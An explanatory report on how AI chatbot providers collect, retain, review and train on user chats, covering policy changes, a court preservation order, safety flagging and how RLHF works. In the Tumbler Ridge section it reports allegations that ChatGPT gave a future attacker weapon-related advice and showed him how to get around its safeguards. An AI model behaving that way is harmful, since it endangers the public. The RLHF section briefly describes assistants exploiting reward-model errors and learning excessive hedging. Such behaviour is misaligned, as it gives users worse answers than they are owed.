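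Anthropic also extended how long it kept chats from 30 days to five years for users who allowed training, but kept the 30-day period for those who refused. The five-year period also applied to feedback.

The new terms applied to an old chat only if the user resumed it. Suppose Dana asked Claude about a medical test in March 2025, accepted the new terms in September with training on, and returned to the chat in November to ask one more question. The new terms then applied to that chat, and since Anthropic may use whole conversations, her messages from March probably became eligible for training too. A user could easily do this by accident. Asking the November question in a new chat would have avoided it.

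Anthropic said it wanted the data partly to improve its safety systems and its models' coding. According to heise online, it justified the longer storage by saying that models released in 2025 had begun development 18 to 24 months earlier, and that it expected consistent data over long periods to make its models more stable and predictable. This is a good argument against a 30-day limit, since data collected early in a project would be deleted long before the project ended, but a weaker one for keeping data for five years, more than twice the longest development time Anthropic mentioned.

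Critics objected mainly to the default. Wheeler writes that the change put Anthropic alongside other major providers whose opt-out systems had raised concerns about user agency. King and colleagues describe the change as the abandonment of opt-in, and want lawmakers to require companies to ask before they train on chats. Anthropic did email users about the change, show them the setting and make them choose, but that doesn't settle whether leaving a switch on counts as real consent.

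### What six companies' policies said in 2025

King and colleagues at Stanford University studied what a careful user could learn from company documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. All six companies are members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group for AI safety. The study did not include xAI, which makes the assistant Grok.

For each company, the researchers started with the main privacy policy and followed its links. They also opened an account with each assistant to collect the documents shown during sign-up and in the settings. This gave them 28 documents. They then marked by hand each passage about collecting, storing, sharing or training on data, using categories drawn mostly from California's consumer privacy law. A second member of the team checked each person's work. They did not use language models for this because they were worried about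 mistakes.

They concluded that all six companies appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI kept at least some chats indefinitely. Only Microsoft described removing specific kinds of personal data, such as names and phone numbers, from chats before training. The rules were also scattered across documents. The researchers needed six OpenAI documents to work out what the company did with chats, and important details were often missing from the main policy.

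The study covers what the companies wrote, so it can't show what they did. Where a company said that it "may" train on something, the researchers generally assumed that it did. Amazon's privacy policies didn't mention AI training. The finding for Amazon rests on a notice in its Nova assistant, which told users that Amazon might keep their interactions to improve its services, including AI models. The assumption was correct for OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which have since confirmed in their European training summaries that they train on user data.

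The finding on children is less certain. The researchers report that four of the six companies appeared to train on children's chats. Google did so only for teenagers who had opted in. The other three, Amazon, Meta and OpenAI, allowed users aged 13 and over and did not say that they treated teenagers' chats differently.

Later changes have overtaken several of the findings:

- The researchers wrote that Google offered no clear way to opt out, although their own summary table said that it did. Google now states plainly that Keep activity serves this purpose.
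- OpenAI now lets a parent or guardian manage whether it may train on the conversations of a linked teenager's account.
- Microsoft is no longer the only company to mention filtering personal data. OpenAI and Anthropic now do so too.
- The researchers found nothing in Anthropic's policies about carrying information over from one chat to the next. Claude now has a memory.

Most major chatbots were still training on consumer conversations by default in September 2026, according to *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026). OpenAI still keeps ordinary chats until the user deletes them. To find out what ChatGPT's opt-out does, what it doesn't cover and how long OpenAI keeps chats, users still have to read several help pages.

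### Reports that ChatGPT's switch had turned itself back on

On 9 and 10 September 2026, some users of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, reported that they had turned off ChatGPT's "Improve the model for everyone" setting and later found it on again. The AI Downside's *ChatGPT Trains on Your Chats by Default* (2026), an article on a small site critical of AI, collected some of the reports. One user had turned the setting off the week before and found it back on that morning. Another noticed the change after resubscribing and updating the app. Other users, several of them in the EU, wrote that the setting had stayed off for months or years.

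A separate argument began at the same time over OpenAI's two ways of opting out, a switch and a privacy portal. Edoardo Contente, a developer, wrote in a widely shared thread that having both made it seem as if OpenAI might still train on the chats of someone who had used only one. Thomas Sottiaux replied for OpenAI that this was "flatly false" and that the company respected the choice wherever a user made it. OpenAI's documentation supports him, since it describes either option as sufficient.

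That reply did not explain why anyone's switch would have turned back on. An OpenAI employee in the Hacker News discussion wrote that the company takes great care to respect people's privacy, but did not address the cause either.

The reports are weak evidence because they come from people who chose to post, and people misremember settings. Some may have opted out without signing in and later checked the setting in another browser, where their choice did not apply. But several people independently described the same problem, and at least one had noted when they changed the setting. A fault that resets the switch after some updates or changes of plan would be consistent with both these reports and those of users who had no trouble. Nothing in the reports shows that OpenAI reset the switch on purpose.

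If the switch did turn itself on, OpenAI might treat chats from that period as eligible for training, and turning it off again would apply only to new chats. Users worried about this can check the setting after each update or change of plan and delete any sensitive chats from the period when it was on.

### How a court order suspended deletion

OpenAI promises to erase deleted chats within 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them. For about four and a half months in 2025, a court order required it to keep deleted chats from everyone with a personal ChatGPT account.

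The New York Times and other news organisations are suing OpenAI for copyright infringement. They wanted to search ChatGPT's output logs, the stored records of its answers, for copies of their articles, and any chat that OpenAI erased might have been evidence. In January 2025 they asked Ona T. Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, to make the company keep everything. She refused, but asked whether OpenAI could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted to delete. OpenAI objected that its users had asked for deletion and that privacy laws around the world provide for such requests.

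The news organisations asked again, with figures suggesting that the number of deleted conversations was significant. OpenAI had still not said whether it would preserve any of them. On 13 May, Wang (2025) ordered the company to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete, even if a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law might require it (*In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation*). Three days later, Wang denied OpenAI's request to reconsider.

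The order applied to the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans and to most API customers, according to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025). It did not apply to ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu or API customers with Zero Data Retention. As worded, it must also have covered temporary chats on the affected plans, since OpenAI would normally have deleted those. If Dana had deleted her rent conversation that June, it would have disappeared from her screen as usual, but OpenAI would have had to keep a copy.

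OpenAI called the order an overreach. Bloomberg Law's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025) reports that Wang told a hearing on 27 May that the data would not become public and that the order was "not forever". OpenAI then appealed to the district judge, Sidney H. Stein, who upheld the order on 26 June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), Stein thought it a "permissible inference" that some users would delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright. Even if some did, the order also applied to people who had deleted chats about their health or marriage.

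The order did not let OpenAI train on the deleted chats. The company stored them separately, gave access only to a small legal and security team, and said it could use them only to meet its legal obligations.

In August the court approved a plan for OpenAI to sample some of the chats marked for deletion, after which the two sides would discuss the order's future, according to MLex's *OpenAI, news outlets' plan to sample chat data approved by US judge* (2025). They agreed to end the duty to keep new deletions as of 26 September. The terms are in the US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), filed on 9 October:

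- OpenAI went back to deleting new chats under its ordinary rules.
- It had to keep the chats it had already saved under the order, except those from the EEA, Switzerland and the UK.
- It also had to go on saving the logs of accounts linked to about 90 listed web domains, many of them news sites, wherever the users were.

OpenAI describes the remaining archive as limited user data from April to September 2025. The archive probably starts in April because chats that users deleted late that month had not yet been erased when the order arrived in May.

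In November 2025 Wang ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million anonymised logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT User Logs in Copyright Suit* (2025). That is a small share of the "many, many billions of conversations" that OpenAI retains, according to the January hearing. In July 2026 the news organisations asked the court to penalise OpenAI, accusing it of deleting ChatGPT logs and hiding tools that could search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. In November 2026 the case was still awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a full trial, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026). A chat that an American user deleted in July 2025 may therefore still be in OpenAI's archive.

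## Conversations flagged for safety review

Opting out of training does not stop a provider from checking conversations for misuse. Suppose Dana has opted out, and her landlord has just ignored her third letter. She types "I could kill him" and asks for a firmer letter. Software may flag the chat as a possible threat. A human reviewer may then read it, the provider may keep it for years, and some providers may use it for training despite her opt-out.

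These checks apply whatever the user's plan or privacy settings. *OpenAI report reveals it scans chats to stop spies and criminals* (Çıtak, 2025) reports that OpenAI monitors all ChatGPT chats for safety, including those of users who have opted out of training. Google tells Gemini users that it uses their chats, including temporary chats and those held with Keep activity off, to protect the public "with help from human reviewers".

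### From a score to a decision

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (28 April 2026) gives the fullest account of the process. Software first scans what people write and how they use their accounts. A classifier scores a chat for, say, threats of violence, and flags the chat if the score passes a threshold. OpenAI also uses blocklists, reasoning models, and hash matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known illegal files.

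When a classifier finds that one of ChatGPT's answers goes against the model's safety training, the system immediately blocks the answer. OpenAI admits in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that some answers got through because the classifier underestimated how serious they were.

Trained staff then assess the flagged chat. They read the surrounding conversation and look at the user's behaviour over time, because software can detect an alarming phrase without identifying what the person meant. A reviewer who saw Dana's earlier messages about rent would probably dismiss the flag. Read literally, OpenAI's account means that a person assesses every flagged chat, but the company gives no numbers.

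If the reviewer finds a serious violation, OpenAI closes all of the user's accounts and tries to stop them from opening new ones. The user can appeal. In a milder case, a provider could only warn the user. OpenAI investigates a small number of cases in more depth, rating the risk against set criteria, and may notify the police. If a teenager's account is linked to a parent's and reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI may alert the parent without sharing the conversation.

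Child sexual abuse material has its own procedure. OpenAI (2025) reports it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, an American organisation that reviews the reports and sends them to the police. A report may include the material itself and information about the user and the victim.

### Why most flagged chats can be innocent

An accurate classifier can still be wrong about most of the chats it flags. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 chats with an assistant break the rules. The classifier catches 95% of those, or 950, and wrongly flags 0.5% of the other 999,000, or 4,995. Of the 5,945 flagged chats, 84% don't break the rules.

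The reason is the low base rate, the share of all chats that break the rules. Here only one chat in 1,000 breaks them, so even if the system rarely flags innocent chats, its mistaken flags outnumber the correct ones.

Now suppose that a person, or a slower and more capable model, checks the flagged chats and confirms 90% of the correct flags and 5% of the wrong ones.

| Stage | Chats that break the rules | Innocent chats | Innocent share |
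|---|---|---|---|
| All chats | 1,000 | 999,000 | 99.9% |
| Flagged by the classifier | 950 | 4,995 | 84% |
| Confirmed by the second check | 855 | About 250 | About 23% |

The second check clears about 4,745 innocent conversations. It also wrongly clears 95 real violations, which brings the total missed to 145. A person doing this check would have to read almost 5,000 innocent conversations, some of them probably very private.

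The improvement depends on the reviewer having new information. A reviewer who sees only the sentence that misled the classifier may well make the same mistake. If the reviewer confirmed 40% of the wrong flags instead of 5%, 70% of the confirmed flags would still be wrong. Reading the whole conversation therefore makes the check more accurate, but also exposes more of the user's life.

### What a flag does to an opt-out

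A provider can use a flagged chat to enforce its rules, train a detector, or train the assistant. An opt-out applies differently to each of these uses.

Enforcement does not involve training a model. If a reviewer reads Dana's chat and decides not to close her account, the provider has respected her opt-out because no model has changed. She may still feel misled if she thought opting out would keep people from reading her chats.

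A provider that labels the chat as harmless and trains a classifier on it has trained a model on the chat of someone who opted out. The risk to Dana is fairly small, because an ordinary classifier produces a score and cannot repeat her words to a stranger. There is also a good reason for the exception, since people who plan to misuse an assistant could otherwise opt out, and the classifier would learn little from the cases it is supposed to catch.

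Most people who opt out probably think they are refusing to let their chats train the assistant itself. The argument about detectors is weaker for this kind of training, since a company can catch misuse without training its public model on flagged chats. A company might reply that real attempts at misuse are the best examples for teaching an assistant what to refuse.

The table shows what the providers' wording allows when a user has opted out and has not sent feedback.

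| Use of a flagged chat | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcing the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training a detector | Yes, expressly | Unclear | Unclear |
| Training the assistant | The wording permits it | Ruled out by the general promise, but flagged chats can follow different rules | No |
| Retention period | Up to 2 years; scores up to 7 years | Deleted chats may stay beyond 30 days for security or legal reasons | 72 hours; up to 3 years for chats that a reviewer has seen |

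OpenAI promises that once a user opts out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". This promise may not cover safety classifiers, even though they are models. The company warns that flagged conversations can follow different rules, and it openly makes an exception for its Daybreak security programme.

Google's explanation of its legal grounds under European law has a similar gap. Google gives "updating safety classifiers and model filters" as an example of how it uses Gemini data to prevent harm, but does not say there whether that data includes temporary chats or chats from people who have turned Keep activity off.

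Anthropic is the most explicit of the three and has the broadest exception, which applies to any conversation flagged for safety review, whether or not anyone later confirms a violation. In the invented example above, Anthropic could use all 5,945 flagged chats, and most of the users whose opt-outs it overrode would have done nothing wrong.

### How Anthropic's exception has widened

Anthropic promised in its *Privacy Policy* (effective 5 June 2024) not to train on consumers' chats except in a few cases, including when a chat was flagged for "Trust & Safety review". Anthropic could then use the chat to improve how it detected violations and enforced its rules, including by "training models for use by our Trust and Safety team".

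ConductAtlas compared Anthropic's January 2026 policy with the one that took effect on 8 July 2026. Both allow Anthropic to use flagged chats to "detect harmful content, enforce our policies, or advance AI safety research", even if the user has opted out. A newer version dates from 10 September 2026, but according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Privacy Policy*, it mainly changes the section on Korea.

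The permitted purposes have therefore widened. Improving a filter for the company's own enforcement team is fairly narrow, but "AI safety research" could include training an experimental model to misbehave in order to study it, or testing a new way of making Claude refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic also now writes that it "will" use flagged chats, where in 2024 it wrote that it "may".

The July version also widened the description of what software might flag, adding "harmful content" as a separate ground alongside content that potentially violated Anthropic's Usage Policy. A chat in which a user describes hurting herself could now fit the description even if she isn't breaking any rule.

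The 2024 policy was not quite as limited as its main clause suggested. Further down, Anthropic said that it also trained "internal generative models", which produce text rather than scores, on flagged content. The 2026 wording includes these models among Anthropic's trust and safety models, which is, if anything, a narrower description.

It is less clear whether Anthropic can train Claude itself on these chats. In December 2024, Axios' *What Anthropic's AI knows about you* reported that the company used flagged chats to improve its abuse detection, "though not the models themselves". Anthropic's *Model Training Notice*, as it stood in December 2026, lists flagged chats among its sources of training data. It states that Anthropic may use personal information from any of those sources at each stage of training, from pretraining to making the model helpful, which would include training Claude.

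Anthropic's help page *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?* still has the older, narrower wording about models for the company's Safeguards team. A user who read only that page would expect Anthropic to train only detectors on flagged chats. The notice permits more, but that doesn't prove Anthropic has trained Claude on the flagged chats of people who opted out.

Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* summarizes every revision from December 2024 to July 2026 without mentioning the new purposes. The July summary tells users they can control whether their conversations "are used to improve Anthropic's AI models", but they can't control this for flagged chats.

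### What remains on file

When software flags a chat, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years, compared with 30 days for an unflagged chat that the user has deleted. It keeps the classifier's scores for up to seven years. For the last five of those years, Anthropic could still have a record that Dana's chat scored highly for violence but no longer have the text that would show why the score was wrong.

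Before training on flagged content, Anthropic separates it from the user's ID. The company can relink the two to enforce its rules, so the chat is not fully anonymous.

How long Google keeps a Gemini chat seems to depend on whether a person reads it. Google mentions safety reviews in the same passage as its three-year limit for reviewed chats, but does not say whether that limit replaces the usual 72 hours when a safety reviewer has read a temporary chat. Three years is the more cautious assumption.

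### OpenAI's account of police referrals

In a post on 26 August 2025 about users in mental distress, OpenAI described when it refers cases to the police. If its systems detected someone planning to harm others, a small team would review the conversation and could ban the account. If the reviewers found an imminent threat of serious physical harm to another person, OpenAI might tell the police. It was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, "to respect people's privacy given the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

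Many users were angry, as Al-Sibai reported in *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*. Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Scanning Users' ChatGPT Conversations and Reporting Content To Police* (2025) relayed criticism that the practice seemed to contradict OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's call for chats to have the same kind of privacy as conversations with a therapist, lawyer or doctor.

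The comparison with therapists can also support reporting. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) discussed a 29-year-old woman who had asked ChatGPT for help with her suicide note. ChatGPT did not encourage her to kill herself, but it did not alert anyone. A human therapist would have had to, whereas OpenAI had decided to break confidentiality only when a user was a danger to others.

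*OpenAI reads ChatGPT in case of doubt with*, from heise online, asked whether OpenAI would contact the police where the user lives or where the company has its headquarters. The user's local police could do more, but OpenAI would need to know where the user was.

### The Tumbler Ridge account

In June 2025, two months before that post, OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a young person in Tumbler Ridge, a remote town in British Columbia. According to the Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026), the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police but decided the activity did not meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account instead.

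In February 2026 the same person, by then 18, killed eight people and injured about 25, according to the police account in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). OpenAI contacted the RCMP after the attack.

The Standard, citing The Wall Street Journal, reported that about a dozen OpenAI employees had debated what to do about the account. Some saw signs of real-world violence and urged the company's leaders to alert the authorities, but they decided against it. The threshold at the time was a "credible or imminent plan for serious physical harm to others".

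Later that month, OpenAI said it had since changed its rules and would have referred the content to the police under the new ones (*OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter's messages*, 2026). By April it was describing its criteria as flexible, so that a case could qualify even if the user had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. It also wrote of a "risk" of harm, where the earlier test had required a "plan". The written criteria did change, but the claim that they would have led to a referral comes from the company under criticism, which already knew about the attack when it made the claim.

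In September 2026, British Columbia sued OpenAI in California for failing to warn the police about chats the company had flagged. The province also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026).

The dispute grew that week when an American journalist published some of the attacker's conversations. ChatGPT had allegedly given a vivid description of how effective a shotgun would be in a classroom, according to The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT conversations* (2026). It had also taught the attacker how to get around its safeguards, as Vennavally-Rao reported in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (2026). The province's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to ensure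 accountability for AI, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026).

In November, a media report further alleged that ChatGPT had given the attacker advice on assembling and using 3D-printed weapon accessories in the months before the shooting (Joveski, 2026, *Report alleges ChatGPT gave Tumbler Ridge advice on making 3D-printed weapons*). If ChatGPT gave any of this advice after June 2025, the ban had not kept the attacker off ChatGPT.

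The allegations concern two separate failures: OpenAI's decision not to call the police and ChatGPT's answers to the attacker. A stricter reporting rule would not have made those answers safer.

### Whether companies should report more

The case for reporting more users to the police is that closing an account takes away one tool but leaves the person as dangerous as before, perhaps with another chatbot. The police can visit the person and check whether they own guns or have worried other people. The police may also already know something that makes an ambiguous chat urgent, whereas OpenAI had only its own records.

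Supporters can also point out that a company is a poor choice to set the threshold, because it has to deal with users angered by an unexpected police visit, while strangers suffer most of the harm from a missed attack. A legal duty would take part of that decision away from the company and apply to its competitors too.

The strongest objection is the number of false alarms. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 10 chats in a million come from people about to attack someone, and that the two checks work as well as in the earlier example. Both checks would flag about 9 real cases and about 250 innocent ones, so 97% of the reports would be mistaken. Armed officers at the door could be dangerous for some of those 250 people, and the police would have less time for the 9 real cases.

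More reporting could also discourage people from talking. Someone with violent thoughts he doesn't intend to act on may confide in a chatbot because he is ashamed to tell anyone else. If he expects to be reported to the police, he may say nothing, and the assistant can't steer him towards help. OpenAI's privacy argument for not reporting self-harm also applies to him. A determined attacker can use a model that runs on a home computer, where no company reads the chats.

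These objections are strong against sending every flag to the police, but weaker against the kind of referral that OpenAI rejected in June 2025. By then, software had flagged the account, people had reviewed it, and some of them believed the danger was real. A lower threshold for police referral at the last stage of human review might have helped, and it would add far fewer false alarms than automatic reporting. More scanning would not have helped, because the software had already caught the account.

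How many it would add depends on how often reviewers see an account like this one. If OpenAI's staff argue over five such accounts a year, the company could report them all and the police could look into each one. If they argue over five thousand, most of the reports would concern people who were never going to hurt anyone.

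## Rating, ranking and rewriting answers

Human reviewers also read chats that nobody has flagged. Google's reviewers, for instance, assess Gemini's answers and suggest better ones, but Google doesn't explain how this feedback changes the model. Researchers have published the usual methods, which start with people rating an answer, ranking several answers, or rewriting one.

Suppose a reviewer receives the letter from Dana's landlord, her request, and the assistant's first draft, which misses the June date and accepts the rent increase.

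### What each task teaches

A rating is a score for a single answer, such as 2 out of 7 for Dana's draft. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked contractors to score answers on this scale when they built InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). The contractors also answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer followed the instruction and whether it gave harmful advice.

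With enough ratings, a model can learn to predict the score of a new answer. Ratings also show when every available answer is bad. But people use scales differently, so one reviewer's 5 may be another's 3, and a low score doesn't show what a good answer would have said.

A ranking puts several answers to the same request in order. This avoids the problem of scales, because the reviewer only has to decide which answer is better. It is also efficient, since ranking four answers gives six comparisons between pairs, and ranking nine gives 36. But a ranking has no absolute standard, so if all four drafts miss the June date, the most polite one still ranks first.

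Some developers therefore ask annotators how much better the preferred answer is. For the image features of Meta's Llama 3, annotators chose between two answers and recorded their preference on a seven-point scale, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024).

In a rewrite, the reviewer supplies the answer the assistant should have given. For Dana, that would be a letter saying that the rent can't rise before June. A developer can train the model to imitate the rewrite, and can also pair it with the original draft, with the rewrite labeled as the better version. The pair is especially informative if the reviewer changed only the sentence about the date, because that sentence must then be what makes the rewrite better.

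Rewriting is slow, and the reviewer has to know the right answer. Meta made edits optional for Llama 3's annotators because of the trade-off between volume and quality. *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a less laborious method, used for a model that handles images and text. Annotators ranked the answers and also picked one that needed little editing to correct.

### From comparisons to a reward model

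A reward model takes a request and an answer and produces a number, the answer's score. Reviewers who rank answers never supply such numbers, so developers need a formula that connects scores with choices. They usually use the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B))

Here P(A beats B) is the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B, and r(A) and r(B) are the reward model's scores for the two answers. σ (sigma) is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where e is about 2.718. It turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the two scores are equal, z is 0 and the probability is 50%. If A scores 2 points higher than B, the probability that a person prefers A is 88%.

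The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores. Adding 10 to both would leave it unchanged, so a score of 1.2 means nothing by itself. Ouyang and colleagues fixed the zero point by shifting the scores so that the answers written by their contractors averaged 0.

To train the reward model, developers measure how badly it predicted each human choice. This measure is the loss:

loss = −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser))

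The winner is the answer the reviewer preferred, the loser is the other one, and ln is the natural logarithm. The loss is close to 0 if the reward model gave the reviewer's choice a high probability, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches 0. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the average loss over all comparisons.

### One comparison, worked through

Suppose draft A of Dana's letter mentions the June date and draft B accepts the increase. The reward model scores A at 1.2 and B at 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is 0.69, so the model gives A a 69% chance of being preferred to B.

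If the reviewer prefers A, the loss is −ln 0.69, or 0.37. If the reviewer prefers B, which the model predicted with only 31% probability, the loss is −ln 0.31, or 1.17.

Training raises the score of the answer the reviewer picks and lowers the score of the other. Both changes are proportional to the probability the model had given to the answer the reviewer didn't pick, which is 0.31 if the reviewer picks A and 0.69 if the reviewer picks B. The less expected choice, B, therefore moves the scores more than twice as far. The table shows the result if each score moves by the full 0.31 or 0.69, a much larger step than a developer would use.

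| | Before | Reviewer picks A | Reviewer picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | – | 0.37 | 1.17 |
| Score of A | 1.20 | 1.51 | 0.51 |
| Score of B | 0.40 | 0.09 | 1.09 |
| Predicted chance that A wins | 69% | 81% | 36% |

The developer changes the two scores indirectly, through training, which adjusts the weights that produce them. Those weights also produce the scores of every other answer, so a correct judgment about Dana's letter may improve the scoring of other letters about contracts and dates, and a careless one may make it worse.

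### Training the assistant on the scores

The reward model never talks to users. Its job is to score the assistant's practice answers during reinforcement learning. When the scores come from human judgments, the whole procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. As Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, the developer tries to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

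r(x, y) − β × ln( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

In this formula, x is a request, y is the assistant's answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. The assistant in training gives answer y to request x with probability π(y | x), and the model it started from does so with probability π₀(y | x). That starting model has usually learned to imitate example answers. The developer chooses β (beta), a positive number that sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The average covers many requests and the assistant's answers to them.

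Suppose the assistant has become 20 times as likely as the starting model to write a certain reply. The logarithm of 20 is about 3, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.3, which lowers a reward model score of 1.2 to 0.9. A reply that is as likely as before has no penalty, because the logarithm of 1 is 0.

Without the penalty, training would exploit the reward model's mistakes. If the reward model slightly overvalued apologies, the assistant might end up apologising to Dana's landlord in every sentence. The reward model wasn't trained on letters like that, so its high score would be meaningless. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty keeps the assistant close to the kind of text the reward model scores accurately, and stops it from giving the same high-scoring answer every time. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also recommends collecting new judgments as the assistant's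 answers change.

Rafailov and colleagues invented direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the assistant directly on comparisons between answers, without a reward model. The training makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to the starting model. In their tests on models with up to 6 billion parameters, DPO worked at least as well as reinforcement learning.

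### Whether rewrites teach more than rankings

*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs in which one answer is a rewrite of the other with ordinary pairs, in which a person chooses between two separate answers. Annotators read two long answers from a small Llama model, chose the better one, and marked the passages they liked or disliked, giving reasons. The model then rewrote its own answers to fix what the annotators had disliked.

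The researchers trained one copy of the model on the annotators' choices between ordinary answers, and another on pairs in which the rewritten answer beat the original. Based on people's comparisons of the results, the copy trained on rewrites had an Elo rating of 1612, against 1465 for the other. In the Elo system, which chess federations also use, a gap of this size usually means winning about 70% of the time. Annotators took 455 seconds per pair when they marked passages as well as choosing an answer, only 9% longer than when they just chose.

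A copy of the model trained only to reproduce the rewritten answers scored 1377, about the same as the original model's 1383. The score improved when the researchers went on to train on both the original and rewritten answers, so the contrast between them seems to have mattered more than the rewritten example. The experiment was small, with 277 annotated answers and 40 test requests for the human comparison, and the margins of error were wide. Software rewrote the answers using people's comments, so the experiment doesn't show how much a model would learn from a letter written entirely by a person.

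*HelpSteer3* (2025) reports a problem with learning from rewrites. A model trained to edit answers by imitating human edits often copied the original unchanged. People had left most of each text alone, so copying got most of the words right. To fix this, the researchers added pairs of good and bad edits to the training, with copies among the bad ones.

The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* warns against making pairs by inserting deliberate errors into good answers, because the reward model tends to learn the typical signs of editing rather than what makes an answer good. Reviewers who always rewrote in the same style might cause a similar problem. But edits can teach a reward model something about quality. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), a reward model trained on edits chose among several versions of a text, and expert writers on average ranked its choices best. This was true for both language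 models tested and for fiction, nonfiction and marketing.

### InstructGPT

InstructGPT remains a useful example because OpenAI published figures for every stage. The company started with GPT-3, which could continue a text but often failed to follow instructions. It hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI after a screening test.

Most of the requests came from customers who tried early versions of InstructGPT in the Playground, a website attached to OpenAI's API. These customers repeatedly saw a notice that OpenAI could train on their data. Ouyang and colleagues did not use requests from customers' finished apps. They took at most 200 requests per user, removed near-duplicates that began with the same long passage, and filtered the training requests for personal details.

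The table gives the number of requests in each of the three training datasets.

| Dataset | Written by contractors | From customers | What the model learned from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | Answers written by contractors |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | Contractors' rankings of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Scores from the reward model |

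Customers supplied only 11% of the requests used for demonstrations, but 80% of those used for rankings and all of those used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI mainly gained realistic questions from them, which contractors and models then answered. Dana's chat today may likewise be useful mainly for her requests. A developer could discard both of the assistant's drafts and still benefit from knowing what a tenant asks for and how she words it.

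The contractors who produced the training data agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons, compared with 50% expected by chance. A second group, who had no part in the training, agreed with one another 77.3% of the time. The reward model predicted contractors' choices about as well as another contractor might, with 72.4% accuracy for those whose rankings it had learned from and 69.6% for others.

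Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original GPT-3 about 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3 received some worked examples with each request. They also preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. In tasks such as summarising a given text, 21% of InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information, compared with 41% of GPT-3's.

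These results are stronger evidence than a company's usual claim that users like its product, because the test requests came from customers whose data was not in the training set, and the second group of contractors showed similar preferences to the first. But both groups came from the same suppliers, and OpenAI wrote everyone's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues say that they fitted the model to the preferences of particular people, not to human values in general.

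The instructions given to contractors can affect how a model answers. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, InstructGPT answered that there was no way to predict this accurately and listed the factors involved. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it hedged so much partly because they had told contractors to reward humility about uncertain facts. Even if each contractor applied that instruction sensibly, the reward model could still have learned to reward hedging in general.

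### What has changed since 2022

OpenAI no longer trains on API customers' data by default, and its consumer services have become the more obvious source of real requests. Labelling has also become continuous. Every week, Meta updated the pool of models that wrote answers for Llama 3's annotators, so that the annotators were judging the mistakes of current models.

For some tasks, developers have replaced human preferences with automatic checks. Software can run a program against tests or compare the answer to a maths problem with the known result. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, calls this reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards. This method doesn't help much with Dana's letter, because a program could check that the word "June" appears but not that the letter is firm without being rude.

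Companies also describe what they want from a model in more detail. Anthropic said in September 2026 that the later stages of its training are meant to teach the values in Claude's constitution, a public document. It still pays workers to choose between answers, but its account of the training process includes no figures like those for InstructGPT. Outsiders therefore know more about how OpenAI ranked answers in 2022 than about how any of the three companies ranks them now.

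### When reviewers disagree

The Bradley-Terry formula assumes that every answer has one true score and that people perceive it imperfectly. Under that assumption, disagreement is random error, and collecting more judgments reduces its effect. But people sometimes disagree because they want different things.

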